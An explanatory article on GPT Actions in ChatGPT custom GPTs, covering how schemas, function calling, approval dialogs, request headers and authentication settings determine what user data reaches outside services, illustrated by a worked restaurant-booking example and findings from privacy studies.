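# GPT Actions in Custom GPTs: Authentication, Publication Rules and the Collection of User Data

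## What are custom GPTs and Actions, and who is involved?

A custom GPT, or GPT for short, is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has configured for a particular purpose, such as explaining the rules of a board game or helping a child with mathematics. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced GPTs in November 2023 and hosted all of them on its own servers. Some GPTs had Actions, which are connections that let ChatGPT send requests to an outside server during a conversation, for instance to fetch a weather forecast or file a ticket in a company's issue tracker. The person who configures the GPT defines the connection, and OpenAI does not run the outside server. OpenAI scheduled custom GPTs to be retired on 11 December 2026, or on 11 February 2027 for some workspaces.

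### What goes into a GPT

OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists six possible components of a custom GPT. Instructions set its behaviour, tone, goals and boundaries in ordinary language. Conversation starters are sample prompts that show new users what to ask. Knowledge consists of uploaded files for the model to consult, and capabilities are ready-made tools such as web search and image generation. Apps and Actions both connect the GPT to outside services, but a GPT could not have both at the same time. An app uses a tool that the user has connected to ChatGPT. An Action uses an external API that the builder, the person or organisation that configures the GPT, has to define.

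OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPTs* (2023), said that building a GPT requires no coding. Adding an Action takes more work because the builder has to describe an API.

An API (application programming interface) is the part of a computer service that other programs use. It consists of endpoints, which are web addresses that each do one job. Most endpoints need values from the caller, called parameters, such as a city, a date or an email address. The builder describes the API in a schema, a structured text file that follows the OpenAPI standard. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the schema gives ChatGPT the server to call, the available endpoints, their parameters and an identifier for each operation. The other main component of an Action is its authentication setting, which determines how ChatGPT shows the server that it may make the request.

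OpenAI's tutorial *Weather.gov example* connects a GPT to the public API of the National Weather Service, the United States government's forecasting agency. The GPT needs only two endpoints. The first takes a latitude and a longitude and returns the code of a forecast office and a pair of grid coordinates. The second takes those three values and returns the forecast. Each parameter has a name and a data type, and usually a short description. The model uses the names and descriptions to work out which call fits the user's question and what to put in each field.

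OpenAI's *GPT Actions* follows the same example from the user's side, starting when somebody asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington DC. The first request to the Weather Service contains only the city's latitude and longitude, 38.9072 and -77.0369, and nothing about packing, because the schema defines no other parameters. A builder could also define a parameter for the user's email address, or one broad enough to hold the user's whole message, and the model would try to fill it from the conversation. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues found in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (2026) that many GPTs did collect the whole message or conversation.

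### Four parties to one conversation

A chat with a GPT that has an Action involves the user, OpenAI, the builder and the API operator, who runs the server that the Action calls.

The user had to sign in to ChatGPT and then typed as in any other chat. According to OpenAI, GPTs did not use saved memory, the user's custom instructions or previous conversations, so when the model filled in a parameter, it had little information about the user beyond the current conversation. On the web version, however, a user could bring a GPT into an ordinary chat by typing @. The chat kept its context, so the model could also use messages the user had written before adding the GPT.

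OpenAI ran the model, stored the conversation and sent the outgoing request. By default, it did not train models on chats from Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, but it might train on chats from consumer plans unless the user had opted out. At launch, builders who added Actions or knowledge files to a GPT could also choose whether chats with it could be used to improve OpenAI's models.

The builder wrote the GPT's configuration but could not read users' chats. OpenAI made that commitment in its 2023 launch announcement, and its help pages still included it in late 2026. A builder whose GPT had no Action therefore received nothing from a chat. Carrillo and colleagues make the same distinction between apps that consist only of prompts, where the user's disclosures stay on the platform, and apps that call outside services.

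When a custom GPT uses an Action, ChatGPT may send parts of the conversation to the Action's endpoint, according to OpenAI's developer page *Production notes on GPT Actions*. How much of that data the builder receives depends on who owns the server it goes to.

The builder and the API operator are often the same, as when a shop connects a GPT to its own order system or a hobbyist connects one to a small service they wrote and put online. Such a builder still cannot open the user's chat in ChatGPT, but their server receives every value that the model puts into a parameter, and nothing in the schema stops them from keeping those values.

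In other cases the builder and the API's operator are unconnected. A builder who follows OpenAI's weather tutorial has no control over the National Weather Service and sees none of its server logs. *Privacy Policy for GPT for YNAB (Unofficial)*, which covers a GPT for the budgeting service YNAB, says that OpenAI can see the conversation but the GPT's developer and YNAB cannot, although YNAB does see the API requests that reach its servers. This is one developer's account of one GPT, but it fits OpenAI's description of the system.

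The builder of a custom GPT decides what data the API operator receives, even if the builder receives none. Carrillo and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a calendar assistant whose builder instructs it to collect the user's location, preferred times and email address and send them to a third-party scheduling service. The service may state in its privacy policy that it doesn't collect precise locations, but the builder can still have the GPT send them. The policy would then be wrong about data received through this GPT, and the service's operator might not know.

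Developers of conventional apps are usually responsible for data protection, and people expect them to have technical expertise. Carrillo and colleagues argue that because GPTs and similar apps are so easy to make, many of their makers may lack the experience to put security measures or legal safeguards in place. OpenAI told users that it neither audits nor controls how outside services use or store their data, and advised them to use only GPTs whose APIs they trust. To follow that advice, a user has to know who operates the API, which a GPT's name and description may not reveal.

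### From plugins to the GPT Store

Actions descend from an earlier feature, ChatGPT plugins. The 23 March 2023 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* introduces plugins as an experiment, open at first to users and developers from a waiting list. A beta for all subscribers to the paid Plus plan began on 12 May. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, says the company introduced them because a language model's only information comes from its training data, which can be out of date, and because by itself a model can only produce text, so another process has to carry out whatever the text proposes. Twelve outside organisations, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Wolfram, built the first plugins, and OpenAI hosted a web browser and a code interpreter itself.

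The developer of a plugin supplied an OpenAPI schema and a manifest. The manifest was a short file with the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, the type of authentication and a contact address. Users picked plugins from a store and switched them on for a particular chat. According to a guide from MIT Sloan, the business school, the limit was three plugins per session, and users should be cautious about plugins that required a third-party account because OpenAI did not directly verify those services.

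Before releasing plugins, OpenAI asked people to attack the system. They found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The company therefore knew that users' data could be misused about eight months before it launched Actions. It cited the findings as a reason for releasing plugins gradually and making their operation more visible to users.

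GPTs followed on 6 November 2023, with Actions connecting them to external services. OpenAI described Actions as building on the plugin beta and let developers define them with an existing plugin manifest. Authentication caused some confusion at first. In a forum thread, *How to Migrate from ChatGPT Plugins to Actions*, one participant explained that everything formerly in the manifest, including authentication, had become a setting in the GPT editor, and that developers could import their old schema directly. The participant also said that plugins running on a developer's own machine had temporarily stopped working.

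Plugins were add-ons to ordinary ChatGPT. Users chose them, could combine up to three, and otherwise talked to the standard assistant. Plugin developers could influence the model only through the manifest and the schema. An Action sat inside a GPT whose instructions the same builder had written. OpenAI presented this as giving developers greater control over the model and over how it called their APIs, which was an improvement for them. It also meant that one party could now specify what data to request and write the instructions for the assistant that asked the user for it.

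The GPT Store, a public catalogue, was due to open in the month GPTs launched but opened on 10 January 2024. The Hill's *OpenAI launches new store for custom chatbots* attributed the delay to the leadership turmoil at OpenAI in late 2023. Users on the paid Plus, Team and Enterprise plans got access first. By the opening, users had created more than 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*.

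That left no role for the older store. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install plugins or begin new chats with them, and existing plugin chats could continue only until 9 April, as a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, set out. OpenAI maintained that nobody would lose anything; Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes its claim that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. As a list of functions that may well be right. The user's position did change, though, because a plugin user assembled a set of connections and a GPT user accepted the set that a builder had chosen. (The word "plugin" has since come back. OpenAI's intended replacement for custom GPTs in 2026 has the same name, but it is a different product, which bundles instructions, reference files and connected apps.)

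### How many GPTs had Actions

Carrillo and colleagues assembled records of 343,122 distinct GPTs, using data from 2024, and found that only 8,192 of them, about 2.4%, had at least one Action. The other 97.6% had no Action through which a builder or an API operator could collect data.

The percentage is a better guide to public GPTs than to all GPTs. OpenAI's store had no complete index, so the researchers used a third-party listing site and a dataset collected by others, which together covered perhaps a ninth of the 3 million GPTs then in existence. They consider the sample representative in its range of categories. If the same share held for all 3 million, about 70,000 GPTs would have had Actions. The true share could well have been higher, because a company that builds a GPT for its own staff has an obvious reason to connect it to internal systems, and such GPTs are unlikely to appear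 on a public listing site.

The count also doesn't measure how many people used these connections. Carrillo and colleagues cite figures for January 2024 of over 3 million GPTs and about 6.1 million visits a month, or about two visits per GPT. With so low an average, a great many GPTs must have had almost no users apart from their builders, while a few popular ones received much of the traffic. One heavily used GPT with an Action could have sent out more personal data than thousands of abandoned ones.

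## What happens when a GPT calls an Action?

When a user asks a GPT for something that needs an outside service, the model writes a request and OpenAI's servers send it to the service's API. The API sends a reply to OpenAI, and the model uses it to write an answer.

### How the model decides to make a call

The builder pastes the schema into the GPT editor or imports it from a web address. According to OpenAI, the editor then shows either the operations it detected or validation errors. Carrillo and colleagues explain that when somebody uses the GPT, the Action's description and parameters become part of the model's context. The context is all the text the model works from when it writes a reply, including the builder's instructions and the user's messages.

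Actions rely on function calling, OpenAI's general method for connecting a model to other software. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build their own applications, describes the steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a description of each available function. OpenAI inserts these descriptions into the system message, a block of text that comes before the user's messages. If the model selects a function, it replies with the function's name and a value for each parameter, usually written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The model can't contact a server itself, so the application makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then writes its answer or requests another call.

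With an Action, ChatGPT takes the role of the application. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT works out which API call is relevant, generates the JSON input and then executes the call. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) likewise traces a query from the user through the model to the outside server and back.

ChatGPT relies mainly on the description at the top of the schema to determine whether an Action is relevant to a question. If a GPT calls the wrong endpoint, or none, OpenAI's first suggestion is to make the descriptions clearer. Builders can check the result with the editor's Test button, which shows the detailed input and output of each call.

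### A restaurant booking from start to finish

Suppose that a restaurant builds a GPT that can find free tables and reserve them. The restaurant runs its own API, which has two endpoints. One uses GET, the usual method for fetching information over the web, and returns the free tables. The other uses POST, the usual method for submitting information, and records a reservation. A schema for this Action could look like this:

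```yaml
openapi: 3.1.0
info:
  title: Table booking
  description: Finds and reserves tables at the restaurant.
  version: 1.0.0
servers:
  - url: https://api.example.com
paths:
  /tables:
    get:
      operationId: findTables
      summary: List free tables
      parameters:
        - name: date
          in: query
          required: true
          schema: {type: string, format: date}
        - name: time
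          in: query
          required: true
          schema: {type: string}
        - name: party_size
          in: query
          required: true
          schema: {type: integer}
      responses:
        "200": {description: Free tables}
  /reservations:
    post:
      operationId: bookTable
      summary: Reserve a table
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
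            schema:
              type: object
              required: [slot_id, name, email]
              properties:
                slot_id: {type: string}
                name: {type: string}
                email: {type: string}
      responses:
        "200": {description: Reservation details}
```

A user called Tom Reed writes to the GPT: "Could we get a table on Friday the 16th, around 8? It's me, my wife and the two kids. She's just finished chemotherapy so we're celebrating, and she can't have raw fish yet. Book it under Tom Reed, tom@example.com."

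The message contains a date, a time and enough information to work out the size of the party, which is all that `findTables` needs. ChatGPT sends this request:

```
GET https://api.example.com/tables?date=2026-10-16&time=20:00&party_size=4
```

The restaurant's server replies:

```json
{"slots": [{"slot_id": "F16-2000-07", "time": "20:00"},
           {"slot_id": "F16-2030-02", "time": "20:30"}]}
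```

The first slot fits, so the model goes on to `bookTable`. By default ChatGPT asks the user to approve a POST request before sending it. Once Tom agrees, the restaurant receives the following:

```
POST https://api.example.com/reservations

{"slot_id": "F16-2000-07", "name": "Tom Reed", "email": "tom@example.com"}
```

The server returns `{"status": "confirmed", "reference": "K4821"}`, and the model writes Tom a message confirming his table for four at 8 pm on 16 October. OpenAI advised developers to return raw data like this instead of sentences, because the GPT uses the data to write its own reply.

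Tom's whole message goes to OpenAI. The restaurant gets much less:

| Words in Tom's message | What the restaurant receives |
|---|---|
| "Friday the 16th" | 2026-10-16 |
| "around 8" | 20:00 |
| "me, my wife and the two kids" | 4 |
| "She's just finished chemotherapy so we're celebrating" | Nothing |
| "she can't have raw fish yet" | Nothing |
| "Tom Reed, tom@example.com" | The name and email address, unchanged |

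The restaurant learns that four people are coming, but not that they are a couple with two children. Tom didn't type the number 4 or the month and year of the booking. The model inferred them because the schema required a number and a full date. A request can therefore contain information that the user only implied.

The two requests also carry their data differently. This GET request puts its values in the web address, which web servers commonly log. So the restaurant may keep a record of the date and party size even if its developer never wrote code to store them.

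### Why a broad schema sends more

The remark about chemotherapy stays with OpenAI because neither endpoint has a field for it. If the restaurant adds an optional text field called `notes`, with the description "Anything the staff should know", the model will probably write in it that one guest can't eat raw fish, which Tom would want, and may well mention the chemotherapy too. If the restaurant adds a field called `original_text`, described as the user's full request, the model is likely to copy in everything Tom wrote.

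The model can't check whether the service behind an Action needs a field, and looks in the conversation for something that matches. Carrillo and colleagues saw this when they sent test messages through a résumé-building Action with fields including contact details, salary and past jobs. The model tried to fill every field from the message and left empty values where it found nothing. With a weather Action that had a single location field, it sent only the location, as the user had written it. These were manual tests of a few Actions, so they can't show how reliably models fill optional fields in general. But they support the researchers' conclusion that over-collection comes from how broadly builders define the parameters.

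A builder can limit what a field accepts by setting its type. `party_size` takes an integer, so it cannot hold a medical history. For dietary needs, the restaurant could replace a free-text field with an enum (a fixed list of permitted values) containing "vegetarian", "nut allergy" and "no raw fish".

The schema can also affect what the GPT asks the user. In OpenAI's weather tutorial, the builder's instructions tell the GPT to ask for a location if the user hasn't given one. A restaurant that required a phone number could have its GPT ask Tom for one in the same way. Because the question would come from an assistant inside ChatGPT, Tom might not think of answering it as filling in the restaurant's form.

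OpenAI's guidance favoured narrow schemas, although mostly for reasons other than limiting data collection. Its guide to data retrieval suggested that builders remove methods their GPT wouldn't use, since this constrains what the GPT can do. OpenAI also tells developers who use function calling not to make the model fill in values the developers already have. That advice is meant to make calls more accurate, but leaving out a field also prevents the Action from collecting data through it.

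### What the technical limits mean for users' data

OpenAI set several limits on the size and format of Action requests, but these had little effect on whether a request contained personal data.

Each request and each reply had to be under 100,000 characters. That is more than 16,000 English words, at about six characters per word including the space, and enough for a long conversation. A GPT could send more in total by calling its Action repeatedly.

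A call timed out if the round trip took longer than 45 seconds. By then the server might already have received and stored the data, so data could leave the chat even when a call failed. For example, the restaurant might have recorded Tom's reservation even though ChatGPT showed him an error.

Requests and replies could contain only text, not images or video, but the text could include links to files. OpenAI's *Sending and returning files with GPT Actions* explains that a POST request could link to up to ten files from the conversation, including files the user had uploaded, images ChatGPT had generated and files its code interpreter had created. Each link expired after five minutes, but this did not affect copies the operator's server had already downloaded. Each link also came with the file's name, which can itself reveal information; one of OpenAI's examples is "2023 Benefits Booklet.pdf".

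An Action could receive files only if the builder included a parameter called `openaiFileIdRefs` in its schema. The restaurant's schema doesn't have this parameter, so its Action can't receive files. An API could also return up to ten files of 10 MB each, though not images or videos. Those files became part of the conversation, and ChatGPT could include them in later Action calls. If a GPT had Actions for two different services, ChatGPT could in principle send a document from one to the other.

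All traffic had to use TLS 1.2 or later on port 443, with a valid public certificate. TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS websites, prevents anyone on the network between OpenAI and the restaurant from reading Tom's email address. But the restaurant's server decrypts the request, so TLS doesn't limit what the restaurant can read or keep.

The limits on descriptions were 300 characters for an endpoint and 700 for a parameter. These were quite enough to ask for a user's whole message. One parameter description that Carrillo and colleagues quote asks for the original request behind the call, says that the text will help to improve the API, and tells the model to redact names. It comes to about 250 characters. (The redaction didn't work when the researchers tested an Action of this kind.)

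### Does a request identify the user?

Requests probably carried an identifier for the conversation and one for the user that lasted up to a day. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's developer forum, since the production notes for Actions don't list these identifiers.

The identifiers date from the time of plugins. In a 2023 thread, *Consistent conversation id in a header?*, a developer wanted to recognise requests that belonged to the same chat. An OpenAI employee replied that he had just added two headers to every request. Headers are lines of information sent with a web request, separate from its parameters. One held a conversation ID that stayed the same from message to message, and the other held a user ID that stayed the same across conversations but expired every 24 hours. Another participant gave their names as `openai-conversation-id` and `openai-ephemeral-user-id`.

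Developers later reported the same headers on Action requests. In *Matching GPT user to database records*, one developer says that OpenAI sends the conversation ID, the GPT's ID and a user ID that changes, and adds that OpenAI doesn't want developers tracking its users. A developer in *Is 'openai-ephemeral-user-id' unique per Custom GPT?* tested the user ID by sending messages from one account. The ID stayed the same across chats with one GPT but changed when the user switched to another GPT. That would stop two builders from matching their users by comparing IDs.

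Carrillo and colleagues found no session correlators (values that link separate requests) in the three Actions they tested. They caution that other kinds of Action, or Actions with a different authentication setting, might have them. The test may also have missed both IDs, because the paper says the test servers printed the parameters of each request, which don't include headers. If the servers printed nothing else, they wouldn't have shown the IDs. OpenAI may instead have removed the headers before the test, but the forum reports are specific and agree with one another, so it seems more likely that the test didn't capture them.

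The conversation ID would connect Tom's search for a table with the reservation that followed. Only the reservation contains his name, but the restaurant could use the ID to attach his name to the search too. The user ID expires daily, but this also gives limited protection. If Tom returned to the same chat the next day, the old conversation ID would arrive with a new user ID, and an operator that had stored the IDs from both days could link the two user IDs.

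Action calls came from a published range of OpenAI's own addresses, so the operator didn't receive the user's IP address with the request. (Signing in through OAuth is different, because the user's browser opens a page belonging to the outside service.) The headers didn't seem to include a location either. In *Openai-subdivision-1-iso-code is missing for actions*, a developer who had read about a regional header for plugins found the conversation ID on Action requests but no region. Likewise, in Carrillo and colleagues' weather test, the server received no location derived from the user's IP address.

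Some metadata identified the software and the GPT. OpenAI lists Actions under ChatGPT-User, the label its systems use when they visit a site at a user's request. If a service used OAuth, it returned the user after sign-in to an address that contained the GPT's ID, as OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* shows. Every later request carried that user's access token. The token is far more useful to an operator for identifying a user than a temporary ID, because it belongs to an account.

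Builders couldn't add custom headers, except for one that could hold an API key. A developer in *Custom Header / Authentication Issues* quotes a warning from the GPT editor that it was ignoring a parameter because the schema placed it in a header. Anything the model took from the conversation therefore had to go in the URL or the request body.

### Can a builder push the model to make a call?

In its production notes, OpenAI advises builders not to write descriptions that encourage the GPT to use an Action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service. It also advises against prescribing specific triggers, because ChatGPT will use an Action automatically when it is appropriate. One of OpenAI's bad examples is a description with instructions to offer a to-do list whenever the user mentions any type of task. The recommended version describes the list only as a way to add, remove and view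 the user's items.

For the restaurant, "Finds and reserves tables" follows this advice. "Whenever the user mentions food, check for free tables" would break it, and the GPT might then send the restaurant a date and party size from someone who only wanted a recipe.

OpenAI presented these rules as best practices and described no check that would enforce them. The editor's validation checks whether the schema is a usable OpenAPI document. The developer forum thread *Why is my custom GPT not logging every answer?* suggests that a builder could go against the advice. The builder had defined an endpoint for logging each user's query together with ChatGPT's answer, and had told the GPT that using it was a critical requirement. The builder complained that ChatGPT often skipped the step, but the GPT evidently sent some of the logs, and the builder reported no warning or rejection from OpenAI. This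 is a single case, and the GPT may have been a private one that OpenAI had no occasion to review.

A builder who wanted users' messages could also collect them more dependably in a way the advice didn't cover. Adding an `original_text` field to `bookTable` would collect Tom's message during a call he had asked for, so the description wouldn't need to prompt the model to make an extra one.

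## What do users see and approve before data are sent?

Before a GPT sent data to an outside service, ChatGPT usually showed the user a dialogue with buttons to allow or refuse the call. For some calls, depending on the builder's schema, the user could also choose "always allow" to stop later prompts.

### When did ChatGPT have to ask?

The relevant setting is the consequential flag, which builders write into the schema as `x-openai-isConsequential`. It applies to one operation at a time, so a single Action can treat its endpoints differently. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking a hotel room and paying for it on the user's behalf. These were the rules:

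| Flag in the schema | When ChatGPT asked | "Always allow" button | Booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | Before every call | No | Neither endpoint |
| `false` | Until the user chose "always allow" | Yes | Neither endpoint |
| No flag, GET request | Same as `false` | Yes | `findTables` |
| No flag, any other request | Same as `true` | No | `bookTable` |

The restaurant's schema contains no flags, so the defaults apply. If Tom chooses "always allow" when the GPT first searches for a table, ChatGPT will run later searches without asking. It will still ask him to approve each reservation, because `bookTable` uses POST.

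The restaurant can change that with one extra line:

```yaml
  /reservations:
    post:
      operationId: bookTable
      x-openai-isConsequential: false
```

Tom now gets an "always allow" button for reservations too. If he clicks it, the GPT can make further bookings in his name without his approving each one.

Users couldn't make this change themselves. In a forum thread that began in December 2024, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a user still got a prompt for every call after selecting "Always Allow" in a GPT's privacy settings. The prompts stopped only when the flag in the schema was `false`, and another participant confirmed that this worked for POST requests. The default therefore stopped users from approving all future purchases with one click, but the builder could remove that protection.

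Builders who asked about the flag on the forum treated it as a way to get rid of an interruption. Several complained that the prompts made voice conversations with a GPT unworkable. In *How to stop custom GPT displaying Confirm+Deny buttons?*, a builder whose GPT used a remote database wanted one confirmation per conversation, not one per message. The solution was to add the flag to each Action. These threads contain no sign that the builders wanted to hide anything.

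Microsoft 365 Copilot reads the same flag, and Microsoft tells developers to set it to `true` for any action with side effects in an external system. OpenAI's production notes include the hotel example but no such rule.

### Why GET requests are a weak point

The defaults make sense as a guard against unwanted changes, since an unwanted reservation causes more trouble than an unwanted search. But a request can disclose personal data without changing anything on the receiving server.

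Suppose that the restaurant adds the free-text `notes` field to `findTables`, so that it can suggest a suitable table. ChatGPT might then send this:

```
GET https://api.example.com/tables?date=2026-10-16&time=20:00&party_size=4&notes=One%20guest%20has%20just%20finished%20chemotherapy
```

By default this request counts as non-consequential, so it is sent without a prompt if Tom chose "always allow" during an earlier search. The same sentence in the body of a POST request would have triggered a prompt, even though the restaurant would learn the same thing. Microsoft's rule wouldn't help here, because it also concerns side effects rather than disclosure.

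A builder couldn't turn off the prompts without the user, though. According to OpenAI's notes, setting the flag to `false` only makes the "always allow" button appear. A participant in *GPTs allow requests all time* also thought, but wasn't certain, that users still had to choose "always allow" on first use. But that one click also covers requests that ChatGPT hasn't written yet, and Tom may have clicked it when the request contained only a date, a time and the number 4.

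### Could a call run with no prompt at all?

After a user chooses "always allow", a call can run without further approval. It is less clear whether a call could run without any earlier approval. On its help page for users, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT "may ask" for approval, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action. OpenAI used similar wording on its page for builders.

*This warning will scare some users*, written in November 2023 by the builder of a GPT that summarises YouTube videos, provides a little evidence of how approval works in practice. The builder described a question that led to four calls, one to find three videos and three to get their transcripts and comments. Users had to approve the first call, but whether they had to approve each of the others was "hit or miss". Some calls therefore apparently ran on an approval given for a different call, although the builder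 didn't mention whether those users had chosen "always allow".

The dialogue's Allow/Deny button has also failed to appear at least once. OpenAI's *CustomGPT Allow/Deny button not appeared* (2025) records an incident on 4 December 2025 that lasted about two hours. The title of a related forum thread, *Custom GPT OAuth stuck on “Talking to &lt;domain&gt;”*, suggests that calls hung while the button was missing rather than going out unapproved.

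### What the dialogue displayed

In November 2023 the dialogue showed a warning that "some info will be sent" to an outside service. According to the builder of the video GPT, users could see the data by hovering over the request, but nothing explained what the request was for. He wanted a label such as "Getting transcript from YouTube". By March 2024 the dialogue read "Custom GPT wants to share this info with…", according to a builder in the thread *Custom GPTs*.

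The buttons also had different names at different times. Forum users in 2024 described "Confirm" and "Deny", while OpenAI's 2025 incident report uses "Allow/Deny". *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (Ma, Maidhof and colleagues, 2025) lists three options: "Allow" for one call, "Always Allow" for continuing permission and "Decline". The paper describes the continuing permission as covering the GPT, but a forum user in 2023 complained of having to set it separately for each endpoint.

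It is harder to establish how much of the outgoing data users saw. Carrillo and colleagues write that users agreed to calls without first seeing the specific data, which doesn't quite fit the 2023 account, in which the data appeared when users hovered. Both accounts could describe the same design if users could see the data by hovering but most approved the call without doing so. OpenAI says in its production notes and late-2026 help pages that users may have to approve a call, but not what the dialogue shows them. None of these sources mentions a way to edit the data before approving the call.

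Even a full display of the data would not show why the service collects them. A participant in the 2023 thread imagined a "kid safe GPT" instructed to send every question to a moderator for approval. A parent might click "always allow", and the builder would then receive everything the child asked.

### Can OpenAI's two statements both be true?

OpenAI told users on its help page that builders cannot view individual conversations and that relevant parts of a user's input may go to third-party services that OpenAI does not audit.

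The first statement is about the transcript OpenAI stores. Ma and colleagues found that the builder of a GPT without Actions could see only the number of conversations and the average rating. The second statement is about the values an Action sends to the API operator, who may also be the GPT's builder.

Those values can come close to a transcript when a parameter is as broad as `original_text`. If the GPT calls the restaurant's API after every message, the restaurant can reconstruct Tom's side of the chat. OpenAI's statement that builders cannot view conversations would still be true within ChatGPT, but it wouldn't mean that the restaurant couldn't read what Tom wrote.

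In its 2023 launch post, OpenAI wrote, "Your chats with GPTs are not shared with builders," and said that if a GPT used third-party APIs, "you choose whether data can be sent to that API". BigDATAwire (2023) quoted the same sentences the next day, so they were in the original announcement. "Not shared" is a broader claim than "cannot view", and it is hard to defend for a GPT that sends whole messages to its builder's server. The phrase "third party" adds to the problem because it suggests someone other than the builder.

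Users were promised a choice, but it covered only whether a call went ahead, not which parts of their message it contained. If Tom wanted the table without mentioning the chemotherapy, he had to decline and rephrase his request. The later wording, that ChatGPT "may ask", was less reassuring but described the flag more accurately.

### What users and builders believed

Ma and colleagues, of Aalto University in Finland, the Universitat Politècnica de València and King's College London, interviewed 23 people in June and July 2024. According to their poster about the study, nine were professional builders, eight built GPTs mainly for themselves and six only used them. The researchers recruited through the OpenAI forum, Reddit, LinkedIn and Prolific, a service that finds research participants, and also wrote to 300 builders directly. The interviews lasted 69 minutes on average.

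Participants explained where they thought their data went in three scenarios: a basic GPT with no outside connection, a GPT with Actions, and a GPT with Actions that also required a login to another service. The researchers then compared the answers with OpenAI's documentation. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts, labelling passages by theme. After revising their list of codes, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

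For the basic GPT, seven participants wrongly believed that the builder collected their conversations. One of them had used a GPT to write her CV and assumed that its builder had received her city, education and work experience. None of the nine professional builders made this mistake. Going by the paper's participant numbers, four of the eight people who built GPTs for themselves did, as did three of the six who only used GPTs.

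For GPTs with Actions, twelve participants thought that third parties or builders collected data too, which is broadly right, but most of them didn't know what data. One, who had built two GPTs, was confident that an academic search GPT would send out only an article's title and summary, even if he accidentally included his name. Others assumed that the outside service received everything, including their login details. The GPT builder's view is about right when the schema is narrow but badly wrong when it has a conversation parameter, and users had no easy way to find out which kind of schema a GPT had.

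In the login scenario, most participants expected the sign-in to protect their account details, but three feared that builders or other companies could get their passwords. Another participant said she clicked by mistake while making an event invitation and found her calendar open.

These beliefs affected what people did. Six participants with building experience worried less about other people's GPTs because they knew builders couldn't read chats. This reasoning is sound for a basic GPT but not for one with an Action. Five participants paid close attention to the calls a GPT was about to make and preferred to approve them one at a time. One closed a GPT because it needed approval to contact an outside website for a simple task. Others had stopped worrying about privacy, often because they felt their data was already everywhere.

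Participants also disagreed about who should protect users. Some thought it was the builder's job, while six who had built GPTs saw it as OpenAI's. One of those six said he would feel responsible if his GPT made money, but for now it was "just a freebie".

The study included only 23 people, so it can't show how common any of these beliefs were. The participants were probably better informed than most users, since they had to pass a short knowledge test about GPTs to take part. They also described their own behaviour in the interviews, and nobody watched them respond to an approval dialogue. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a quantitative study of people who use ChatGPT at work, points out that research on such tools has paid too little attention to the gap between people's privacy concerns and their behaviour. Fewer participants may well have read the dialogues carefully than the interviews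 suggest.

### Letting users edit what a GPT sends

Carrillo and colleagues propose that ChatGPT show an editable preview of the outgoing data. Tom would see each field and its value before ChatGPT sent the request. He could delete the remark about chemotherapy from `notes`, keep the one about raw fish and approve the rest. If he deleted a value the restaurant required, such as his email address, the booking would presumably fail, but he would at least learn that it was required.

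Ma and colleagues similarly recommend notifying users about data collection before a call and giving status updates during and after it. They also suggest telling users of basic GPTs that the builder cannot see the chat, which would have corrected the most common mistake their interviewees made.

A preview would have to show the actual values being sent. ChatGPT's dialogue for apps, the other kind of outside connection, has instead listed categories of data. In *Data sharing consent dialog misrepresents form field schema as actual user PII*, a user reported that this could be misleading. When the user asked an app to create a form for new employees, the dialogue listed social security numbers and bank accounts among the data to be shared, although the app was receiving only the names of the blank fields.

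Neither research team tested an editable preview with users, who would have the same complaint about it as about the existing prompts. A GPT that makes four calls to answer one question would show four previews, and a person using voice couldn't read any of them. ChatGPT could show fewer by previewing only requests that contain personal data or free text, whether they use GET or POST. Tom's first search would then go through without interruption, and ChatGPT would ask him to approve the one that mentioned chemotherapy.

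## How do the three authentication options work?

A builder could set an Action's authentication to None, API key or OAuth. The setting determined which credential, if any, ChatGPT sent with each request. With None, it sent no credential. With API key, it sent the same key for every user of the GPT, and with OAuth, it sent a token specific to each user. A GPT with several Actions could use a different setting for each.

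### None: anyone can call the endpoint

The default option was `None`. If the restaurant keeps it, both endpoints accept any well-formed request from anyone. That does little harm for `findTables`, since the restaurant probably shows its free tables on its website anyway. It is riskier for `bookTable`, because someone who learned the address could write a short script to reserve every table on a Saturday night under invented names. The server would have no credential to distinguish the script from the GPT.

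OpenAI suggested None for a user's first interactions with a service, because some people leave when they have to sign in. In its production notes, OpenAI says builders should consider limiting how many requests an endpoint accepts and may want to accept requests only from its published addresses. Both precautions matter most for open endpoints. Restricting addresses would block a script running on somebody's laptop, but not a second GPT, which anybody could build with an Action that called the restaurant, because its requests would also come from OpenAI's addresses.

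Builders disagreed about how much this mattered. In the forum thread *GPT Actions, Bearer token authorization*, one recommended an open endpoint for private GPTs and thought that non-technical users "wouldnt even have a clue how to abuse it". Another replied that a person who lost access to the GPT could keep calling the endpoint, and that the builder might face a large bill or a ban from the service behind it. The second builder is right that the calls could continue, since removing someone from a GPT changes nothing on the server.

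Users aren't anonymous just because an Action has no authentication. Tom still gives his name and email address when he books, and his requests before then probably carry the temporary conversation and user IDs. In *Consistent conversation id in a header?*, a developer wanted a conversation ID specifically for people who had not signed in.

### API key: one secret for every user

An API key is a long random string that works as a password for a program. The restaurant generates one and the builder pastes it into the GPT editor. OpenAI encrypted the key in its database, and ChatGPT sent it in a header with the GPT's requests. OpenAI listed three formats, Basic, Bearer and custom header, which look roughly like this:

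```
Authorization: Basic k-81f2
Authorization: Bearer k-81f2
X-Api-Key: k-81f2
```

The first two options use the standard header for credentials and differ in the label before the key. In the third, the builder chooses the header name to suit the service.

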